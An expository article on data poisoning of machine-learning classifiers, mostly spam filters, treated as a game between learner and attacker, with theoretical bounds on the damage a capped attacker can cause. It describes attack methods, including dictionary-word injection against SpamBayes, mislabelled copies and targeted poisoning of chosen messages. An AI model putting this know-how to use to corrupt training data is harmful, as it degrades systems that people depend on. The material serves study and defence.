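# Limits on injected probability mass in data poisoning, and what they mean for outlying points

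## Data poisoning as a game between a learner and an attacker

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. It is possible whenever developers train a system on examples from sources they do not control, such as incoming email, public web pages or user reports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Much of the later work treats poisoning as a mathematical game between a learner and an attacker, with a set of permitted moves for each and a score. One rule of the game sets how much of the training data the attacker may supply, and the results depend heavily on that amount.

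### A spam filter and its errors

A company might train a spam filter on 1,000 messages its staff have received, each labeled spam or legitimate. These messages are clean, meaning nobody has tampered with them. If an attacker then sends 30 more and the company trains on all 1,030, the attacker has written about 2.9% of the training data.

The filter is a classifier, a rule that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. A simple version counts certain words in a message, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results and a constant to get a score. It labels the message spam if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. Messages that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, where the label changes from one class to the other. If the filter counted only two words, the boundary would be a straight line on a graph of the two counts. Training sets the weights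 and therefore the position of the boundary.

To choose well, the learner (the training procedure and whoever selects and runs it) needs a measure of error, called a loss. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average over a set of messages is the error rate. A small change in the weights usually leaves this loss unchanged, so it gives little guidance on which way to adjust them. Many procedures therefore use a substitute such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), where y is +1 for a spam label and −1 for a legitimate one, and s is the score. A legitimate message with a score of −2 has a hinge loss of 0. At −0.4 the filter's answer is still right, but the message is close to the boundary and the loss is 0.6. At +3 the answer is wrong and the loss is 4.

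Under the 0-1 loss, the attacker's 30 messages can add at most 30/1,030, or about 0.029, to the average, however badly the classifier gets them wrong. The hinge loss is unbounded. One injected message with the label spam and a score of −999 has a loss of 1,000, as much as a thousand messages on the decision boundary.

The company cares about the loss on future mail, which it cannot observe. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK* that supervised learning instead picks the classifier that makes the average loss on the training data small, a method called empirical risk minimization. This average is a good stand-in for future loss only if the training data and future data come from the same probability distribution. Most attacks break that condition by changing the distribution of either the training data or the future data.

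### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning changes the training data in order to move the decision boundary of the fitted filter. Evasion leaves the training data and the filter alone and changes the message that the filter classifies. For example, a spammer might replace a letter in a telltale word with a digit so that the message falls on the other side of the unchanged boundary.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give an example of the second tactic. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts contain the same words, so a filter that uses only individual words cannot distinguish them. If the harmless text enters the training data as legitimate mail, the later pitch gets through. The plan fails if the company does not retrain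 the filter before the campaign starts.

Poisoning can also make a filter block good mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter in real use, with messages that contained long lists of ordinary words and would be labelled spam in training. The filter came to associate those words with spam. With 101 such messages added to a training set of 10,000, accuracy on legitimate mail fell so far that they judged most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

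The two kinds of attack can occur together. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the inputs he wants the classifier to get wrong.

### Players, moves and payoffs

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the game as a sequence of steps. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, possibly knowing that choice, decides how to corrupt the training data, the later test data, or both. The algorithm then trains a classifier on the corrupted training data, and the outcome depends on how the classifier's predictions compare with the true labels.

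The score is the players' payoff. Barreno and colleagues assign each player a loss for every answer the classifier might return. They assume, mainly to simplify the explanation, that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain exactly equals the other's loss.

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) mostly puts the attacker in the lead. In the spam example, the attacker picks the 30 messages, and the learner then finds the weights with the smallest loss on all 1,030. The attacker chooses his messages so that those weights do badly on a separate set of clean messages. This game is not zero-sum, because the learner's loss and the attacker's are measured on different data. A common shortcut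 uses the loss on the 1,030 training messages for both players. Lu and colleagues caution that this may misstate the damage on test data. Thirty messages of gibberish with contradictory labels would raise the training loss but might not change the filter's answer on any real message.

Huang and colleagues let the defender move first, while Lu and colleagues usually let the attacker do so, largely because they count different things as the defender's move. The defender normally chooses a training procedure before the attack, but always fits the weights after it. Lu and colleagues regard either order as realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning, and report that the order significantly affects their results.

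A leader also has to account for ties, since two sets of weights may fit the 1,030 messages equally well but give different results on new mail. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026), which uses Stackelberg games for a different security problem, describes the two usual conventions. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour under the optimistic convention and against the leader under the pessimistic one.

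In simultaneous play, the learner and the attacker each choose without seeing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own.

### Why a player may need to randomize

Suppose the company has time to hand-check only one kind of spam-labelled mail before it trains the filter, either messages that resemble newsletters or messages that resemble invoices. The attacker has to write all 30 of his messages in one of those styles. His payoff is the number of legitimate messages per 100 that the trained filter blocks. The figures are invented.

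| | Attacker imitates newsletters | Attacker imitates invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Company inspects newsletters | 1 | 7 |
| Company inspects invoices | 5 | 3 |

In every cell of this table, one side would do better by switching moves. If the company always inspects newsletters, the attacker imitates invoices and gets 7. The company then switches to inspecting invoices, which lowers the figure to 3. The attacker responds by imitating newsletters and gets 5, so the company goes back to inspecting newsletters. A fixed choice of one move is called a pure strategy, and this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

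A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. If the company inspects newsletters with probability 1/4 and invoices with probability 3/4, an attacker who imitates newsletters expects 1 × 1/4 + 5 × 3/4 = 4, and one who imitates invoices expects 7 × 1/4 + 3 × 3/4 = 4. If the attacker imitates each with probability 1/2, the company expects a loss of 4 whichever category it inspects. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 4.

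In the same example, moving first is a disadvantage. If the company must choose a single category and the attacker sees the choice, its best option is to inspect invoices, which limits the damage to 5. An attacker who must reveal his style first can guarantee only 3. Randomizing closes this gap between 5 and 3. Even if the company announces its probabilities, the attacker gets no more than 4 as long as the actual draw stays secret.

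By Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many moves has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extend this reasoning to a poisoning game with a continuous range of moves. In their game, the defender chooses how strictly to filter the training data, and a pure equilibrium is very unlikely to exist.

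### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Solving the game requires a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capacity.

Poisoning attacks differ in how broadly they aim to cause errors. An indiscriminate attacker wants a spam filter to fail on a wide range of mail, perhaps so that users switch it off and see his advertisements. A targeted attacker wants to change the filter's answer on chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the spam folder, and so sends spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. This may hardly change the filter's average error, so average error is a poor measure of whether the attack worked.

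An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe answers. Huang and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They add that assuming the attacker knows everything may make the analysis too pessimistic. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on a family of classifiers usually trained with the hinge loss, also assumes that the attacker knows the training data. It acknowledges that this is generally unrealistic, but argues that a real attacker could use a substitute sample from the same distribution and that the assumption yields a worst-case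 analysis.

Capacity is what the attacker can do to the data. Lu and colleagues distinguish adding new points, which requires no break-in, from altering points the learner already holds, which usually does. Capacity also includes limits on what the attacker's data can contain. In Nelson and colleagues' work, the attacker could write any message body but could not freely choose the headers, and every message he sent was labeled as spam in training.

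The parts of a threat model vary independently, and an attack may still be possible when the attacker has little of one. The crudest form of the attack on SpamBayes used an English dictionary and required knowing only the victim's language. The targeted version relied on information about a particular email. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

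### Why unlimited capacity makes the game uninformative

Now let the attacker send as many messages as he likes, with labels of his choosing. Suppose he copies each of the 1,000 clean messages and submits the copy under the opposite label. The company holds 2,000 messages, and every text appears once as spam and once as legitimate. Imagine a second company whose true labels are all the reverse of the first company's, under the same attack. It would hold exactly the same 2,000 messages. Any training procedure must therefore produce the same filter for both, and wherever that filter is right for one company it is wrong for the other. The two error rates add up to 100%, so for at least one of the companies the filter is no better than a coin toss. (If the procedure itself involves chance, the same holds on average.)

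*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains that a learner cannot reliably estimate even an average when half the data are fake, because the fake half can be an exact copy of the real half shifted some distance away, and nothing in the data indicates which half is real. Larger shares of fake data allow more alternatives. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that an adversary who leaves only a fraction γ of the sample intact can arrange the whole into 1/γ well-separated clusters, or ten if a tenth is intact, any of which could be the true one.

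Once the attacker supplies more than half of the training messages, he no longer needs symmetry. If he adds 99,000 messages to the company's 1,000, a filter that misjudges every clean message and fits all of his has an average 0-1 loss of 1%. Empirical risk minimization will favour that filter over one that gets the clean mail right and his messages wrong. Every row available to the company in the table above now contains an entry as bad as guessing or worse, and the company has no reason within the game to prefer one defence to another.

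There are ways around this, but each changes the task. Charikar and colleagues show that if the learner may return a short list of answers, it can in many settings guarantee that one of them is close to the truth, even when most of the data are fake. The learner can then use a small set of verified examples to pick out the right answer, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Barreno and colleagues find it hard to see how anything useful could be learned from data wholly under the attacker's control, but they still point to strategies that make the attacker's job harder.

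When a learner must return one classifier and has no verified data, the usual remedy is a mass cap, an assumption that the attacker supplies no more than a stated small share of the training data. Huang and colleagues call a version of this the insertion model, in which the attacker has unlimited control over a small fraction of the data. The cap limits the number of points but not their content. In the SpamBayes experiment, with 204 attack messages, about 2% of the training set by number, one variant of the attack contained roughly 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all 10,000 original messages.

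## The cap on injected probability mass

A mass cap limits how many training points the attacker supplies, but most of the theory expresses it as a limit on probability. Let P be the clean distribution, the one that training examples would follow if nobody interfered. For the spam filter, P covers messages together with their labels. Let A be any distribution over labelled messages that the attacker likes, and let ε be the contamination share, meaning injected points as a fraction of all training points. The company then trains on draws from the mixture

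Q = (1 − ε)P + εA.

Each training example comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from A with probability ε, and the learner cannot see which distribution an example came from. Peter Huber introduced this model in 1964. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) treats it as one of several standard ways to corrupt a sample. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) takes the same approach to a stream of data, where a binary random variable determines whether each arriving point is innocuous or adversarial.

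Under the mixture, the number of injected points varies by chance. If the company draws 1,030 messages and ε is 30/1,030, the attacker supplies 30 on average, and usually between about 20 and 40. Other versions of the model fix the number at exactly 30. The difference rarely matters in large samples, where the proportion of injected points is close to ε. Blanc and Valiant show that their results hold for both versions.

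### Total variation distance and the probability disk

To say how far injection can move the training distribution, one needs a measure of distance. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, use it to define what an attacker may do to a distribution. In symbols, with E ranging over all events,

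d(P, Q) = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|,

where "sup" means the smallest number that none of these differences exceeds.

The mixture Q satisfies Q(E) − P(E) = ε(A(E) − P(E)). Both A(E) and P(E) lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and Q is within distance ε of P. Suppose 20% of clean messages contain the word "refund" and the attacker's share is 2.91%. Whatever A the attacker chooses, the word's frequency in the mixture stays between 19.4%, if none of his messages contain it, and 22.3%, if all of them do.

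The distance can be smaller than ε. An attacker who imitates clean mail perfectly, labels included, sets A equal to P and changes nothing. The distance reaches ε if the attacker sends only messages of a kind that never appears in clean mail, because the probability of that kind rises from 0 to ε. Making those messages stranger does not increase the distance further, so a message with one word never seen in clean mail counts the same as a message with a million.

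We can picture all the distributions within distance ε of P as a disk of radius ε centred on P. Each point of this probability disk is a whole distribution, so the disk is different from a region of the input space that contains most of the clean messages.

Every mixture with share ε lies inside the disk, but the disk also contains distributions that injection cannot reach. For example, suppose there are two outcomes, each with clean probability 0.5, and ε = 0.1. After injection, the first outcome has probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1a, where a is the probability the attacker gives it, so the result can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The disk allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Reaching 0.6 requires moving a tenth of the total mass from the second outcome to the first, but injection scales down the clean mass of both outcomes by the same factor. An attacker limited to injection would need a share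 of 0.2 to cover the same range as the disk.

With three outcomes, the possible distributions form a triangle. The disk is really a hexagon around P, provided P is not too near an edge. The distributions that injection can reach form a smaller triangle inside the hexagon.

The gap matters most for rare events. Since Q contains (1 − ε)P, even the rarest event keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its clean probability. Suppose the two clean probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, with ε = 0.1 as before. Injection can lower the rare outcome's probability only to 0.045, but the disk includes the distribution in which that outcome never occurs. An attacker could reach that distribution by injection alone only if the injected share were 100%. A guarantee that holds over the whole disk therefore covers injection with the same ε, but a guarantee against injection may fail if the attacker can also delete clean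 data.

### Share and ratio

Papers differ in what they divide by. Thirty messages added to 1,000 clean ones give a contamination share of 30/1,030, or 2.91%, and an injection ratio of 30/1,000, or 3%. In general the ratio is ε/(1 − ε). At this size the difference is trivial, but it grows:

| Injected per 1,000 clean points | Injection ratio | Contamination share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 2.91% |
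| 111 | 11.1% | 10% |
| 500 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

An attacker with a "50% budget" might therefore supply a third of the training data or half of it. Clean points still outnumber injected ones two to one if the attacker supplies a third, but an attacker who supplies half can make the data useless, as in the example of copied messages with reversed labels.

Blanc and Valiant express the cap, η, as a share of all points, with ηn injected points in a total of n. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) formally define an injecting attacker's budget as the ratio of added points to clean points. Some results contain both quantities, such as a lower bound in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) that starts from a corruption level η and arrives at a limit involving η/(1 − η). Anyone who compares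 the caps in two papers has to convert them first.

### Related limits on corruption

Several other models also describe the attacker's strength with a single number and are easy to mistake for injection. Blanc and Valiant put most of them into one scheme, which assigns a cost to every possible change to an example. The cost is zero for leaving the example alone, 1/η for a change the model permits, and infinity for one it forbids. The average cost over the sample may not exceed 1, so the attacker can change at most a fraction η of the examples, and only in ways the model permits.

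If every change costs 1/η, the attacker can replace any examples he chooses with anything he likes. Statisticians call this strong contamination, and learning theorists call it nasty noise. This model corresponds to the whole disk, because replacing a point removes clean mass in one place and adds mass in another. In label flipping, changing a label costs 1/η and the attacker cannot change the input, so he can mislabel an outlying message that is already there but cannot create one.

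Leslie Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model is closer to injection. Examples arrive one at a time, each from the attacker with probability η and otherwise from the clean source. The attacker can choose any input and label, and knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.

The p-tampering model also restricts labels. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017), the attacker controls each example independently with probability p, but may substitute only correctly labeled examples that could have come from the clean distribution. For instance, he could send the same true example repeatedly.

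| Model | What decides which examples are affected | What the attacker can supply | Can he erase a rare kind of clean example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's injection | Chance | Any input and label | No |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Any input and label | No |
| p-tampering | Chance | Correctly labelled examples only | No |
| Replacement | The attacker | Any input and label | Yes, if it is rarer than the cap |
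| Label flipping | The attacker | New labels for existing inputs | Only its correct labels |

The results of Mahloujifar and colleagues show how much these details matter. They assume that some available classifier makes no errors at all, and that with enough clean data any classifier which fits every training example is probably accurate. Under those conditions, p-tampering cannot prevent learning for any fixed p below 1. If p is 0.9 and the company has 10,000 messages, about 1,000 of them are an untouched random sample from P. The other 9,000 may be repetitive or unhelpful, but none of them contradicts the truth, so a filter that fits all 10,000 also fits the clean 1,000. The attacker has only reduced the effective amount of data. (The same paper also constructs p-tampering attacks that raise the error on one chosen input.)

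The guarantee disappears if the attacker can look at each example before deciding whether to replace it, even if he must label examples correctly and can replace at most a fraction p of them. The paper's counterexample can be adapted to spam filtering. Let p be 0.1, and suppose mail comes in 20 equally common kinds. Either all 20 are legitimate or only the twentieth is spam. The attacker replaces every message of the twentieth kind with a legitimate message of the nineteenth kind. That is about 5% of the messages, so in a large sample he is very unlikely to reach his 10% limit. The company receives the same data in both cases and never sees the twentieth kind. It can only guess whether that kind is spam, so its expected error, averaged over the two cases, is about 2.5% however much mail it collects.

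Every label in that training set is correct, and the harm comes entirely from the missing twentieth kind. An attacker who could only inject data could not have removed it.

### Attackers who see the sample first

In Huber's original model the attacker is oblivious, meaning he fixes A before anyone draws the sample. He may know P and the learning algorithm, but he doesn't know which 1,000 messages the company will receive. An adaptive attacker, such as a spammer with access to the company's mailbox, sees those messages before writing his 30. Malicious noise falls in between, since the attacker sees only the earlier part of the sample.

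An attacker who sees the sample can produce results that he otherwise could not. Blanc and Valiant give the example of a fair coin and an attacker who may replace half of the tosses. He waits for the results, finds the face that came up less often, and turns those tosses over. The sample is now all heads or all tails, with equal probability. Any two tosses from it always agree, yet across repeated samples they are heads half of the time, which is impossible for independent tosses of one coin, whatever its bias.

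An oblivious attacker can still get the same effect by choosing at random, before the sample arrives, between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, both of which are within distance 0.5 of the fair coin. Blanc and Valiant prove that something similar is true in general if the learner collects m examples and trains on n of them picked at random. Because the attacker does not know which n the learner will keep, any adaptive attack looks almost like a random choice among oblivious attacks. At least one attack in that mixture must do as well as the mixture itself, so the adaptive attacker gains very little over the best oblivious one.

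They conclude that keeping a dataset secret does not add much robustness. This conclusion assumes enough data, and the amount needed can be enormous. Their bound on m grows as n⁴(ln d)²/τ⁴, where d is the number of things the attacker can turn an example into and τ is the tolerated difference between the two cases. If a learner needs 1,000 messages, n⁴ alone is a trillion. If the attacker can write any message of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, (ln d)² multiplies this by about 100 million. The bound may be far from tight, but as it stands, we can conclude little from it about a company with 1,030 messages.

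Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite a statistical test on the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that requires n samples against oblivious injection but at least about n^(4/3) against adaptive injection, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000, the adaptive case would require around 10,000 samples.

Lechner and colleagues proved in 2025 that the gap can be infinite. Their learner has to estimate an unknown distribution from a known class, with an error of at most a constant multiple of the attacker's budget plus a term that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Ben-David and colleagues had already shown that every class learnable from clean data remains learnable in this sense under oblivious injection. Lechner and colleagues found a class that is learnable from clean data but not learnable in this sense under adaptive injection, whatever the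 constant.

Each distribution in the class puts most of its mass on one point that all the distributions share. It spreads a smaller part evenly over a finite set of numbers and puts a far smaller part on an indicator, a point that identifies the set. With clean data, the learner can determine the whole distribution once the indicator appears in the sample.

Suppose the true set is so large that the sample is unlikely to contain any member twice. An adaptive attacker looks at the members in the sample and adds indicators for a much smaller set that contains all of them. The learner has indicators for both sets and cannot tell which are genuine, because it would have received the same kind of sample if the smaller set had been the true one and the attacker had added indicators for the larger one. An oblivious attacker has to choose the smaller set in advance, so almost every genuine member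 would fall outside it and expose the fake. Because the indicators are rare, the attack needs only a tiny budget, but it can cause an error many times larger than that budget.

This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's bound, which depends on the number of possible examples. Lechner and colleagues allow infinitely many examples, and they describe their own problem as somewhat contrived. The number of possible messages of limited length is vast but finite, so the infinite gap does not carry over directly to the spam filter. The polynomial gap in the Gaussian test is probably a more relevant warning in practice. A cap that is guaranteed to work against oblivious attackers may need considerably more data to protect against someone who has read the training set.

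### What the cap leaves open

The cap does not limit what the messages contain, so the attacker can put all 30 in one place in the input space or scatter them, either among the clean data or far from it. He also chooses their labels, unless the threat model restricts them.

Limiting where the attacker can place points requires a separate assumption from the cap on their mass. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) uses one parameter for the poisoning budget and another for the constraint set, the inputs and labels the attacker may choose from. The two are independent, so an attacker might have a tiny budget but be able to place points anywhere, or have a large budget but have to place them close to the clean data. In Blanc and Valiant's scheme, a location constraint would be a further set of infinite costs.

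According to *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), several early attacks required only that each feature take a possible value, regardless of where the clean data lay. In the paper's example, there are 25 training points, and the attacker can inject a point anywhere in a square running from −4 to 4 on each axis. The classifier's error measure on separate validation data rose as the injected point moved away from the genuine ones, and the attacker's best position was on the edge of the square.

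## How much error a capped attacker can cause

A cap on injected mass limits the damage to one idealized learner, wherever the injected points lie. This learner picks the classifier with the smallest 0-1 error on the contaminated distribution Q. That classifier's error on clean data is at most ε/(1 − ε) above that of the best available classifier. With 30 injected messages for every 1,000 clean ones, this bound is 3 percentage points.

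### Deriving the upper bound

Let err_P(h) be the probability that a classifier h gives the wrong answer on an example from the clean distribution P, and define err_A(h) and err_Q(h) in the same way for the attacker's distribution and the mixture. Let h* be the available classifier with the smallest clean error, and ĥ the one the learner picks. Because Q = (1 − ε)P + εA, every classifier satisfies

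err_Q(h) = (1 − ε) err_P(h) + ε err_A(h).

Three inequalities follow:

1. (1 − ε) err_P(ĥ) ≤ err_Q(ĥ), because err_A(ĥ) is at least 0.
2. err_Q(ĥ) ≤ err_Q(h*), because ĥ has the smallest error on Q.
3. err_Q(h*) ≤ (1 − ε) err_P(h*) + ε, because err_A(h*) is at most 1.

Joining them and dividing by 1 − ε gives

err_P(ĥ) ≤ err_P(h*) + ε/(1 − ε).

The argument uses nothing about A except that an error rate lies between 0 and 1, so moving the 30 messages farther from the clean data cannot raise the bound.

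Counting mistakes gives the same figure. Suppose the best filter misjudges 20 of the 1,000 clean messages. Even if it also misjudges all 30 injected messages, it makes at most 50 mistakes on the training set. The filter the learner picks makes no more than 50 mistakes in total, so its error rate on the clean messages is at most 5%, compared with the best filter's 2%. This limit holds even if the attacker read the clean messages before writing his own.

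The attacker can do the full 3 points of damage only if one of the available filters gets all 30 of his messages right while the best filter gets them all wrong. That filter must also make 30 more mistakes than the best filter on clean mail. If no available filter meets both conditions, the damage is smaller.

An attacker who can reach the whole probability disk, not just the part injection covers, may do about twice as much harm. Moving from P to Q changes any classifier's error by at most ε. This move can lower ĥ's error while raising h*'s, so the bound becomes err_P(h*) + 2ε. At ε = 0.05, the bound is 10 percentage points above the best classifier's error, compared with 5.26 for injection.

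### What the bound assumes

The third inequality needs a bounded loss, so it fails for the hinge loss.

The derivation also treats Q as known, as if the company had unlimited data. With a finite sample, the filter that does best on the training messages may do worse on future mail even if nobody attacks. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) bounds this effect with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. With a million candidate filters and 1,000 clean messages, the same method adds almost 19 percentage points to the bound for it to hold with 95% probability. Reducing the addition to one point would take about 350,000 clean messages. These are worst-case figures, and real filters often do much better, but a company with 1,030 messages may be at greater risk from its small sample than from the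 attacker's 3 points.

Finally, the learner has to find the exact minimum, which can be computationally hard even for simple rules. Diochnos gives the example of monotone conjunctions, which would label a message spam only if it contains every word on some list. If the learner only gets within a given margin of the smallest error on Q, the bound increases by that margin divided by 1 − ε.

### Why no learner can do better in general

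Kearns and Li proved a matching limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, with a fuller version in 1993). Valiant had suggested in 1985 that learning under malicious errors might be feasible only at very low error rates. Kearns and Li's learner draws positive and negative examples from two separate sources. Diochnos gives a simpler proof with a single source, and the spam filter can illustrate it.

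Suppose a company receives ordinary messages, which are all legitimate, and delivery notices, which are either all legitimate or all spam, but the company does not know which. Notices make up 5.26% of clean mail, and the attacker's share is ε = 0.05. He sends only notices and gives them the wrong label.

| Training example | Share if notices are legitimate | Share if notices are spam |
|---|---|---|
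| Ordinary message labelled legitimate | 90% | 90% |
| Notice labelled legitimate | 5% (clean) | 5% (attacker) |
| Notice labelled spam | 5% (attacker) | 5% (clean) |

The two columns contain the same numbers, so the company receives the same data in both cases, however much it collects. However its filter classifies notices, it is wrong in one of the cases, with an error of 5.26%. The upper bound at ε = 0.05 is 0.05/0.95, which is also 5.26%. The two results are therefore equal for a filter that always classifies the same message the same way.

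The attack works because the clean notices make up 0.95 × 5.26% = 5% of the training data, and the attacker can match them one for one. If notices were rarer, he would match them with part of his share and fill the rest with honest examples. He can do the maximum average damage using only the kinds of messages that the company already receives.

Kearns and Li show that a learner with a target error of α can tolerate poisoning only if the share of poisoned training examples is below α/(1 + α). A company that wants an error below 5% can therefore tolerate a share of less than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.76%. This limit is information-theoretic, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes, so more computing power doesn't raise it.

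Random mistakes are far less harmful than aimed ones. If each label is wrong with probability 5%, independently of the message, a filter with clean error r disagrees with a fraction 0.05 + 0.9r of the training labels. Filters with clean errors of 2% and 10% would disagree with 6.8% and 14%, so the better filter still has the lower training error. Diochnos shows that this ordering holds for any rate of random label errors below one half, although the learner needs more data as the rate approaches one half. Malicious injection is worse because the attacker can use his whole share on the one kind of message that distinguishes two rules.

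### Randomized answers and one-sided data

The constant in this result does not quite carry over to classifiers that answer at random, although Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for such classifiers. If the company's filter tosses a fair coin for every notice, it gets half of them wrong in both cases, and its expected error is 2.63%. To force an error of 5.26% on such a filter, notices would have to make up about 10.5% of clean mail, and the attacker would need a share of about 9.5%. For learners that may randomize, the two arguments together put the unavoidable damage from a 5% share between 2.63 and 5.26 percentage points.

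The limit also depends on the learner seeing both classes. Kearns and Li prove that a learner trained on only one class may tolerate much less poisoned data. Suppose all spam is of one kind, and 20 other kinds of mail each make up 0.25% of legitimate mail. The company trains its filter only on supposedly legitimate messages. An attacker who controls about 0.25% of the training data can add the spam kind just often enough that all 21 kinds appear equally often. A filter that blocks all 21 loses 5% of legitimate mail. If the spam kind is equally likely to be any of the 21, a filter that accepts even one kind has at least a 1 in 21 chance of letting all spam through.

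### How much data a learner needs near the limit

Kearns and Li also give a guarantee for finite samples when some available rule makes no errors on clean data. A learner with a target error of 5% can accept any rule that disagrees with at most 2.5% of the training examples, provided the attacker's share is below 1.25%, a quarter of the target. For a million candidate rules and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 8,400 examples of each class. That sample size is reasonable, but the tolerated share of 1.25% is well below 4.76%.

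Getting closer to the limit takes more data, and the amount depends on how flexible the set of available classifiers is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d for which the classifiers can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d possible ways. If the classifiers all label a message spam when the count of one particular word exceeds a threshold, and differ only in the threshold, their VC dimension is 1. They can give a single message either label, but they cannot label one message spam and another with a higher count legitimate. The set of linear filters that use the counts of k words has VC dimension k + 1.

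According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner that minimizes disagreements needs on the order of dα/Δ² examples when the share is close to the limit, where α is the target error and Δ is the gap between α/(1 + α) and the actual share. With a share of 5% and a target of 6%, this expression is about 1,400 times d. With a target of 5.3%, just above the unavoidable 5.26%, it is about 480,000 times d. The paper also describes a different algorithm that needs far fewer examples for one family of problems, so the large number of examples is partly due to the method of minimizing disagreements.

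### When the attacker cares about one message

All of these bounds concern average error, so they give little protection against targeted attacks such as the one on a rival's bids. Suppose the bids make up 10 of the company's 1,000 clean messages, and the attacker uses about a third of his allowance to inject 11 copies labeled spam. A filter flexible enough to treat bids separately makes fewer training mistakes if it blocks them all. Its average error then rises by only one percentage point, well within the bound of three, even though it misclassifies every genuine bid.

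*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) formalizes this kind of attack. A training set and a target message are drawn from the clean distribution. The attacker sees both, changes a limited number of training examples, and succeeds if the resulting classifier misclassifies the target. The learner's error is the attacker's chance of success, averaged over training sets and targets. Because the attacker sees the target before changing the data, it can tailor the attack to each target, even if no single attack would work against all of them.

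Knowing the target increases the damage in proportion to the VC dimension, d. Suppose a linear filter counts ten words, so that d = 11, and clean mail contains ten kinds of rare message, each making up 5.26% of the total. The rest is ordinary mail. At ε = 0.05, the attacker has enough messages to make the label of any one rare kind undecidable, and he uses them all on the target's kind. Rare kinds account for 52.6% of possible targets. If their true labels are random, any learner gets half of those targets wrong on average, which gives an error of about 26%. If the same attacker didn't know the target, he could raise the average error of a learner that minimizes error on Q by at most 5.26 percentage points.

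The optimal rates depend on whether the problem is realizable, meaning that some available classifier is perfect on clean data. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that the optimal error in the realizable case is proportional to dε, where ε is now the share of examples the attacker can replace. A deterministic learner, which always returns the same classifier for the same data, can achieve this rate.

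In the agnostic case there may be no perfect classifier, so error is measured as the excess over that of the best available one. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the optimal excess error is on the order of √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. This is much larger than dε when the share ε is small. For d = 10 and a share of one in 100,000, dε is 0.01% and √(dε) is 1%.

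Chornomaz and colleagues explain the square root with an example. Suppose all messages are identical, and each is spam with an unknown probability p, like the flip of a biased coin. A good learner should usually answer "legitimate" if p is clearly below one half and "spam" if it is clearly above. Its chance of answering "spam" must therefore rise substantially as p crosses a range of width 2√ε around one half. The range contains about 1/√ε steps of length 2ε, so on at least one step the chance rises by an amount on the order of √ε. The attacker chooses a p in the middle of that step, then makes it look lower by ε if the target is spam and higher by ε if the target is legitimate. An attacker who can only inject messages shifts the apparent p by about half as much, which changes the constant but not the square root.

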